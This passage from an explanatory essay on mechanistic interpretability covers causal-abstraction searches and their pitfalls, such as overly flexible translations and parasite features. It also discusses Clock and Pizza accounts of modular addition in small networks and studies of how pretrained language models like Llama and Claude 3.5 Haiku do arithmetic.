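The same search gave a less clear result for BERT, a language model that had learned to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Using a rotation, Geiger, Wu and colleagues found what looked like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", and interventions on it matched the algorithm perfectly. But when they searched within that variable, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, each storing the identity of one word rather than the relation between the two. They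 could not split B1 this way in the matching networks.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later applied the method to a larger language model, Alpaca, and had the search learn how many coordinates each variable needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general version that can use any reversible map instead of a rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still uses rotations to study how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts.

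### If any translation is allowed

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that did no better than chance on the matching task. The search found nothing in small networks, but its scores rose well above chance in networks with far more neurons than inputs, because a large random network contains many accidental structures that a rotation can pick out.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on translations, the problem is as bad as it could be. Any algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five conditions hold:

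- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

These conditions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, but large language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

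The theorem is easier to believe if we think of a translation as an enormous lookup table. Each input produces a different pattern in the layer, so the table can match each pattern to its input and list the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After an intervention changes those values, the table gives the algorithm's new output and replaces the pattern with one that makes the network produce it. The network does respond to every intervention as the algorithm predicts, but the table, rather than the network, determines what the output should be.

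If this is allowed, we learn nothing new from the algorithmic level in Marr's scheme. Once we knew which function a network computes, we would already know that it implements every algorithm for that function, as long as the algorithm fits. The matching network would implement both the pairwise circuit and the four-way circuit, and a network that adds would both carry digits from the right and add from the left.

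In practice, a translation has to be learned, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested how easy that is. They trained networks on the matching task and used a second, reversible neural network as the translation. When they used rotations as translations instead, they could find B1 and B2 in the early layers but not in the third layer. With the more powerful reversible networks, they found both in every layer. The score exceeded 80% even for untrained networks.

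They also tested Pythia language models of several sizes on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order in which the two names appear and then picks one. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the search matched the algorithm to models of every size, and perfectly to models with random weights. The models with random weights can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and the ability must have come from the translation. As the largest model was trained, simpler translations became sufficient, and the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

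Even with the powerful translations, the search failed to find an algorithm that stores the first object and computes everything else at the end. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think their translation network was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the failure as a sign of how complicated the required translations are. Both explanations may be right, but the successes on untrained models show that some false matches are easy to find.

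### Rocks, walls and algorithms

Philosophers made a similar argument much earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary physical objects implement every program of a certain simple kind, and in 1992 John Searle said that the wall behind him was running a word processor. A rock, for example, passes through a long series of slightly different physical states. If we label the first as the program's first state, the next as its second, and so on, the rock's history matches a run of the program.

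Many philosophers replied that the labels cover only what happened, not what would have happened. The word processor would have shown a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, but the labelling doesn't identify any part of the wall as a key. In the 1990s David Chalmers added that a program's states have parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between these physical parts.

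The theorem about neural networks avoids this reply because it uses algorithms with separate variables, and interventions on those variables have the right effects, even in cases that never came up in normal operation. The theorem is weaker than Putnam's claim in another respect, because it requires the network to compute the right function, so it doesn't apply to a rock, which doesn't do the matching task.

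Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the result and keep the permissive definition. If the aim is to control a network, any translation that makes interventions work is enough. They conclude that a system can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. Others would rather tighten the definition, and they have three main proposals for what to add.

### Allow only linear translations

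The simplest proposal is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information stored in this form. Evidence from training also supports the restriction, since the Pythia algorithm could be found with rotations only once the model could do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think a network stores the relevant information linearly, but admit they can't justify this preference formally.

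Some networks don't store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a pattern records the symbol, and the pattern's size records the symbol's position. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, although some features of those models need more than one direction.

Linear translations can also find connections that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" to agree with the subject of a sentence. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but doesn't connect to anything after it. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n control the verb, giving "is" when negative and "are" when positive. For "The man next to the counter", g = −1 and n = −1. For "The woman next to the counter",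 g = 1 and n = −1. The model correctly continues both with "is".

We can rewrite g and n as u = g and v = n − 2g without losing information, because n = v + 2u. For the sentence about the man, u = −1 and v = 1. If we copy u = 1 from the sentence about the woman and leave v alone, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and the model switches to "are". Copying in the other direction gives n = −5 and "is". The only link between gender and number here is the way we defined v, but these results make it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural.

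Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a linear translation can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations alone, under stricter conditions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts its own comparisons to linear maps that can't make any pattern larger. That restriction would exclude the translation in this example, but not a parasite feature that needs only a rotation.

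A parasite feature has also turned up in a case where researchers might well have accepted it as real. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. Searches using rotations had failed to find a variable for the carried 1, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one by adding a linear map on two coordinates. Copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions like this often worked. In those two coordinates, however, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the direction that changed the answer was at right angles to it. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up.

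If researchers copy the supposed carry from one sum to another and the tens digit drops, the drop is good evidence only if they didn't train a translation to produce it.

### Require representation

Another proposal is that a system implements an algorithm only if its parts represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for representation that Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023. A part represents something, such as two faces having the same expression, if it carries information about it, the system uses that information for the task, and the part could misrepresent it.

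B2 in the pairwise circuit meets all three conditions. It is 1 when the two faces have the same expression, the answer depends on it, and setting it to 0 while both faces are smiling makes the circuit give the wrong answer. D1 in the four-way circuit carries information about the first pair but seems to fail the second condition, because the answer never depends on it.

The supposed carry in Llama seems to fail the same condition. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the carry's two coordinates from the layer, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't rely on the carry's coordinates to add, though not proof, because models can sometimes make up for missing parts.

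The proposal is harder to apply when the parts are abstract. In the four-way circuit, we can change "whether the first pair is the same" only by setting D1 and replacing the rule for D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to count such an operation as carrying the meaning. On that view, the circuit does use the information, and the proposal excludes very little. The proposal may also be circular, because if a part gets its meaning from its role in an algorithm, we can't use that meaning to decide which algorithm the system implements.

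The third condition raises a separate difficulty. Suppose a network does the matching task perfectly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. A circuit with that exception built into its first test matches the network better than the pairwise circuit does, and under that description the network makes no mistake. To say that the network follows the pairwise circuit and misrepresents that pair, we have to prefer the simpler but less accurate description. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this preference may be justified if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

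### Judge by new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize prediction most. If a child uses the pairwise circuit to match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should be able to match pairs of shapes with pairs of arrows. Only the input to B2 needs to change. If the child fails, we should conclude that B2 never stood for sameness in general.

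There is some evidence that this test separates good translations from bad ones. The powerful translations that Sutter, Minder and colleagues found scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in the search. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear translations helped predict how well language models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The models tended to be right when they processed the new input with the algorithm they already used.

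It is less clear how different the new cases need to be. The parasite features in Pythia and Llama worked on examples that Sutter, Yao and colleagues had kept out of the search, so ordinary held-out examples are not enough to expose them. The new names and currencies are harder tests because they change something that should make no difference under the algorithm.

Learning may offer an even harder test. Suppose a system that can already match shapes with faces learns separately to tell whether two arrows point the same way. If it works like the pairwise circuit, it can pass that result to B2 and match shapes with arrows immediately. If it works like the four-way circuit, it has no separate test for the second pair, so it will probably need examples that combine shapes with arrows. The two circuits are translations of each other, and if every translation counts, no intervention can show that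 a system implements one and not the other. But they still give us different expectations about how the system will learn a new task.

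## Small networks trained on modular addition

Addition modulo n uses the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. It means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock, a clock shows 1. Modulo 59, 10 + 39 is 49, but 40 + 39 is 20.

Researchers studying modular addition began with trained networks and tried to work out the algorithm from the weights, whereas those studying the matching task began with an algorithm and searched networks for it. Nobody disputes that these networks compute modular addition, but accounts of how they do it changed between 2023 and 2025. Researchers first reported one algorithm, then two, and later argued that the two were the same.

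### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

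The trained network places the numbers on circles. It gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. If k is 1, the numbers run round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. If k is 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores each point by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and adds two angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

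cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, and picks the highest:

score for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

On a single circle, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as high. With k = 1, an answer that is one too high scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is one too high scores about −2, because the two are far apart on most of the circles. The choice of frequencies is largely accidental, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces it to the random weights that a network starts with.

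The evidence for this account is strong. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the real scores with the formula's reduced the error. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies using the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. This is a linear translation, but nobody trained it to make an algorithm fit, so it can't have produced the match the way a learned translation can.

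The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily before the accuracy on new pairs jumped. The circles were already forming while the network still appeared to have only memorised the training pairs, and the jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

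*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations and examined whether networks that learn the same task develop the same internal solution. Interpreting networks would be much easier if they did, since an explanation of one would apply to many.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a second algorithm for the same task in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first method, adding angles, the Clock, and trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to collect the same amount from every position. The Clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb). Ordinary attention can do this because the amounts it collects depend on the input, but fixed attention can only add.

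The network with fixed attention computes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, and so does the midpoint of 11 and 3. Both pairs add up to 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, toward 7, and 8 + 6 is also 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, and each of the other totals has its own line. The lines divide the clock face like the cuts in a pizza, and the network must determine which line the midpoint is on to find the total.

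The network doubles the midpoint's angle, which makes opposite directions the same. Neurons can do this approximately, because two of them can compute an absolute value, as in the matching network, and |cos t| − |sin t| is fairly close to cos 2t. The two expressions are both 1 at 0° and both 0 at 45°, and at 30° they are 0.37 and 0.50. The trained network used a version with extra terms.

The two algorithms give these scores:

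- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Suppose n is 59 and w is 2π/59.

| a | b | Right answer | Its Clock score | Its Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 39 | 49 | 1 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the two numbers are at the same point, so the factor is cos 0 = 1. In the second, they are 29 places apart, almost opposite each other. Half the angle between them is about 88.5°, so the factor is the cosine of that, 0.027. The factor also shrinks the scores of the wrong answers, so 49 still comes first, but its lead over 48 and 50 falls from about 0.006 to 0.00015, and a little noise could reverse it. When two numbers are exactly opposite, the method fails. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so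 the midpoint can't distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 10.

Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the pair 10 and 39, the factors on these circles are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39 respectively. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. To reach 100%, it needed three more circles that otherwise contributed little. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

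### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues isolated each main circle of the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated perfect Clock and Pizza scores and found that each formula explains 81% of the variation in the other's scores, so the 75% doesn't mean that the network is partly a Clock. A fit to one formula is weak evidence unless it is well above 81%, as the 95% in the first study was.

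Zhong and colleagues also devised two measures that don't depend on a fit:

| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score changes when the point for a moves slightly with how it changes when the point for b does. In the Pizza, the score depends only on the midpoint of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on the position of the other, so the two effects usually differ.

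Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs that are the same distance apart, divided by its spread among all pairs. If distance alone determines the score, as in a Pizza with one circle, the result is 0. Zhong and colleagues typically found values below 0.4 for Pizzas and above 0.4 for Clocks.

As the proportion of ordinary to fixed attention increased, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly definite point. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to change. Some networks fell in between, and may have used the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had clear circles. In the rest, the numbers seemed to lie on lines or looping curves.

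On this evidence, the two kinds of network compute the same function by different algorithms, as two people do when one adds from the left and the other from the right. The task doesn't determine which algorithm a network uses, since a small change in the network's design was enough to switch it from one to the other.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare them to two programs that search a network of connected points in the same way, visiting all the neighbours of a point and then all of their neighbours, but store the list of points differently.

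The abstract algorithm comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about remainders that is more than 1,500 years old. Suppose we want to add 45 and 56 modulo 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, we can do two smaller sums instead:

- Modulo 7, 45 is 3 and 56 is 0, so the total is 3. The answer must be 3, 10, 17, 24 or another number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.
- Modulo 13, 45 is 6 and 56 is 4, so the total is 10. The answer must be 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 or 88.

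Only 10 is on both lists, and 45 + 56 = 101, which is 10 modulo 91. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number whenever the smaller numbers share no factors.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. A neuron that responds in waves can pick out a coset. If n is 66 and the frequency is 11, the wave repeats every 6 numbers, so a neuron that responds most to 0 responds equally to 6, 12, 18 and all other multiples of 6. But 59, 67 and 113 are prime, so they allow no smaller sums of this kind. With n = 67 and the same frequency, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers. The neuron's response is 1 for 0, 0.996 for 6 and 0.98 for 12, and it keeps falling with each step of 6, dropping below zero at the seventeenth step.

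An approximate coset around a number c is the set of numbers we can reach from c by adding or subtracting a fixed step up to a chosen number of times. The step is chosen to move as little as possible along the wave. In the abstract algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset. The network then adds up the results, and only the right answer is close to the centre of every coset.

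For this to work, the network needs enough frequencies to separate the right answer from the others. McCracken and colleagues calculated that with more than log n randomly chosen frequencies (natural logarithm), there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than 15% of the maximum score. This threshold is about 4 for n = 59 and between 8 and 9 for n = 4,999. Requiring a larger lead or a higher probability changes the number of frequencies needed, but that number still grows logarithmically with n.

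To test this, they trained Clock and Pizza transformers for values of n up to 4,013, and networks without attention for values of n up to 4,999. The values included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

The result fits the new account, but it also fits the old one, because the calculation assumes the Clock formula, in which each circle contributes a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). A better test of the link with the Chinese Remainder Theorem comes from thousands of networks trained modulo 66. They favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which we wouldn't expect from the Clock account alone. However, networks often learned just one such frequency alongside several that gave only approximate cosets, so they weren't carrying out the exact theorem.

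The logarithmic rule doesn't hold for a network with a single hidden layer that receives each number as a row of on-off inputs instead of learning a point for it. Such a network uses about n/2 frequencies, so for n = 59 it uses 29 instead of about 4. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own points, reduces the number of frequencies, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

They describe the abstract algorithm as a solution at Marr's computational level. This seems wrong, because the algorithm includes steps for reaching the answer. It makes more sense as a second, coarser algorithmic level above the Clock and the Pizza, which McClamrock's version of Marr's scheme allows. This coarser level still excludes some systems that add correctly, such as a network that has memorised its answers or a person who adds the numbers in decimal and subtracts n.

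### Whole clusters of neurons

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues made a different objection to the distinction between Clock and Pizza in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025). They grouped the neurons in the first hidden layer by frequency and studied each group, or cluster, as a single object. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 possible input pairs. Each pair gives every neuron in a cluster a value, so the pairs form a cloud of points in a space with one axis per neuron. The researchers asked what shape this cloud has.

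Before it replaces negative values with zero, a typical neuron of this kind adds a wave in a to a wave in b. Let A be the angle of a on the circle, B the angle of b, and s the neuron's shift, which determines where its waves peak. If both waves have the same shift, then

cos(A + s) + cos(B + s) = cos s × (cos A + cos B) − sin s × (sin A + sin B)

Each neuron's shift is fixed, so every neuron in the cluster is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. The cluster's points therefore lie on a flat disc, as in the Pizza, however many neurons it contains. If the two shifts are unrelated, the neurons are weighted sums of four quantities (cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B), and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle, where position depends only on A + B.

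Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then applied this analysis to the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. Both contained the same disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the clusters. To see whether these networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja's team trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. If a neuron's two shifts are equal, the numbers in that pair should be equal too. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the networks with fixed and ordinary attention differed by 0.03. Both differed by 0.17 or more from networks that keep the two numbers side by side instead of combining them. The side-by-side networks formed a torus.

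Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. This is right about the stage they examined, but it doesn't overturn the study by Nanda and colleagues, who found the sum of the angles in the neurons' activations, after the step that replaces negative values with zero. Both findings can be true of one network if midpoints go into the neurons and sums of angles come out. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves find circles in later layers and rings in the final scores.

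Some differences between the two kinds of attention also remain. In networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons already contain part of the sum of the angles before that step. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100, the values for the two kinds overlapped, but the gap between them was still more than half as large as the gap between either kind and the side-by-side networks. The two kinds are much more alike in the shape of their clusters than in how their scores respond to small changes.

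The cluster analysis probably also explains the odd lines and loops in the earlier study. McCracken and colleagues had found that these appear when the two axes of a plot come from different frequencies, so the plot shows one coordinate from each of two circles.

### Leaving out detail and changing the unit

The two 2025 papers share several authors, and both defend the idea that networks learn a common solution. But they make separate claims, and one could be true without the other.

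McCracken and colleagues claim that the networks are the same at a higher level of abstraction. The networks could still differ at a lower level, just as bubble sort and merge sort are different procedures that both sort a list. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the networks are the same at a coarser grain, with clusters of neurons as the units instead of single neurons. Changing the unit does not by itself leave anything out, because the points in a cluster's cloud still record the value of every neuron. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Clock and Pizza do not differ at the stage where Zhong and colleagues placed the difference.

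The side-by-side networks fit the abstract algorithm as well as the transformers do, but their clusters form a torus instead of a disc, so fitting the same algorithm doesn't guarantee the same geometry. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that adding a torus's coordinates in pairs produces a disc, and that every network they studied turns a torus into a circle. This claim is at a still higher level, since it ignores how each network does so.

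Sager and colleagues trained side-by-side networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules. All the networks that generalised had Clock-like scores. Their distance irrelevance was at least 0.976, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained almost none of the remaining variation. However, the networks' design suggests that their clusters would form a torus.

Sager and colleagues conclude that the networks share an algorithm but differ in their circuits, because the number of neurons that carry out the algorithm varies. The effective number was about 154 out of 256 with the standard learning rule, and about 254 with a rule that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal. Networks with larger circuits withstood random damage better, while those with smaller circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by using neurons that addition had left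 idle.

A change of variables can also make two solutions look alike. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found a mixture of all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a few clean frequencies in such a network after relabelling the numbers by their logarithms. Modulo 11, for example, 4 is 2² and 8 is 2³, so 4 × 8 can be computed by adding the exponents to get 2⁵, or 32, which leaves a remainder of 10. The relabelling is a translation, so the new description of the network is no more abstract than the old one, but it is much easier to understand.

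### Testing for the same algorithm

Deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm seems to require working out both algorithms first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva propose a test that avoids this. Their principle is that two descriptions of an algorithm are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. The test approximates this in three steps:

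1. Make a variant of the first network by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to the variant's or to the second network's. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can convert each into the other.
3. Swap the two networks, do the same again, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If the networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

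The researchers tried the test on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two count to detect duplicates. They then made 100 networks for each solution, with different designs and weights, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate.

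Networks with the same solution scored high. The average score within the sorting group was 0.43, which corresponds to the variant being closer in about 79% of comparisons. Between sorting and counting, the average was 0.01, which corresponds to the variant being closer in 99.5% of them. The test separated individual solutions and showed that the sorting methods had something in common. It gave a similar pattern for language models that had to complete a sentence with the right name, with averages of 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models and 0.13 between them.

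The result depends on which changes count as preserving the algorithm, and that choice sets the level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva argue that the question of whether two algorithms are equivalent has no useful answer until a level is chosen. For example, the four sorting solutions are the same if only the sorting matters, but different if the order of the steps matters too.

The test would probably separate the disc and torus networks, although both fit the abstract algorithm for modular addition. A linear map can turn a torus into a disc but not a disc into a torus, because the midpoint of two numbers is the same in either order. Order doesn't matter for addition, but it does for subtraction. A network with a torus still has the order of the numbers available after its first layer, so it could learn to subtract by changing only its later layers. A network with a perfect disc has lost the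 order by then, so it would have to change how it first combines the numbers.

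## Addition inside pretrained language models

A pretrained language model asked for 36 + 59 will usually answer 95. It learned to predict text, some of which contained sums, whereas researchers trained the small networks specifically for modular addition. The theory of addition explains why 95 is right, as it does for a cash register, but not how the model computes it. Researchers have published several explanations of how different models add, and these seem at first to describe quite different processes.

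### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three treat a number below 100 as a single token. The proposal is that a model's activations for a number a are roughly weighted sums of nine quantities:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

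Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a itself places it on a line. One circle and a line make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for the version with four circles. The model then adds by the Clock method, combining the two angles on each circle:

| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the total |
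|---|---|---|---|
| period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The first three circles narrow the answer to numbers ending in 5, and the last one picks out 95. On the period-10 circle, 6 + 9 goes past the top and stops at 5, and nothing carries a 1 from one circle to another.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then overwrote GPT-J's activations for it with the values the formula gives for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activations. A formula built from powers of the number instead of waves raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

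In GPT-J, a few attention heads (parts of the attention step that separately collect information) copy both helices to the last position. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones and held all other neurons at their averages, the model did about 75% as well.

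The researchers don't know how the neurons turn two helices into one for the total, which is the main gap in their explanation. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric rule behind the Clock. The helix for the total also accounted for less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and the researchers think Llama may use other methods as well.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for the model to answer correctly, and most of them respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise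 the score of 158 slightly, and together they raise it above the alternatives.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. It counted a match when the sums that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the sums the rule covers, so a rule may fit a neuron loosely. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memory of whole sums.

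### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features led to the answer. For 36 + 59 they found two paths:

- Rough size: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for totals near 92.
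- Last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for "6 plus 9", which activates one for totals ending in 5.

The paths then join. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The estimate can be up to 4 above or below the correct total and still lead to the right answer, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. The model can do without a carry because the estimate is of the whole total, which already includes whatever the units contribute.

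The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table. An ordinary neuron adds up its inputs and responds above some threshold, so it couldn't recognise totals directly. If it responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3, 2 + 4 or both, because those two pairs together provide the same inputs. But neither of them makes 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations.

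Interventions on the model support the account. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text that contains no sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

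Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### August plus six months

Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a similar kind of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle of twelve, so it could instead have moved six places round the circle.

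The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. Copying the total from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model output February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction, from the question about August into an ordinary sum, made it output 14 or, oddly, 114. This worked in over 60% of cases. Totals of 9 and 21 both mean September, but they produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet converted the totals to months.

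Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that each circle has its own small addition problem, and that the clusters solve these problems in parallel. Disabling the two neurons with period 2 made the model's predictions less certain about whether a total was odd or even.

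Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums, which GPT-J's can't do. For months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one factor for the starting point and the other for the number of steps. This is close to the step missing from the helix account, since the Clock also requires multiplication. In ordinary addition, however, both factors respond to both numbers, which makes the calculation harder to follow.

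Setting the circles to a new total changed the month as expected, but only after the researchers made them ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls its account compelling but incomplete.

### How much the circles explain

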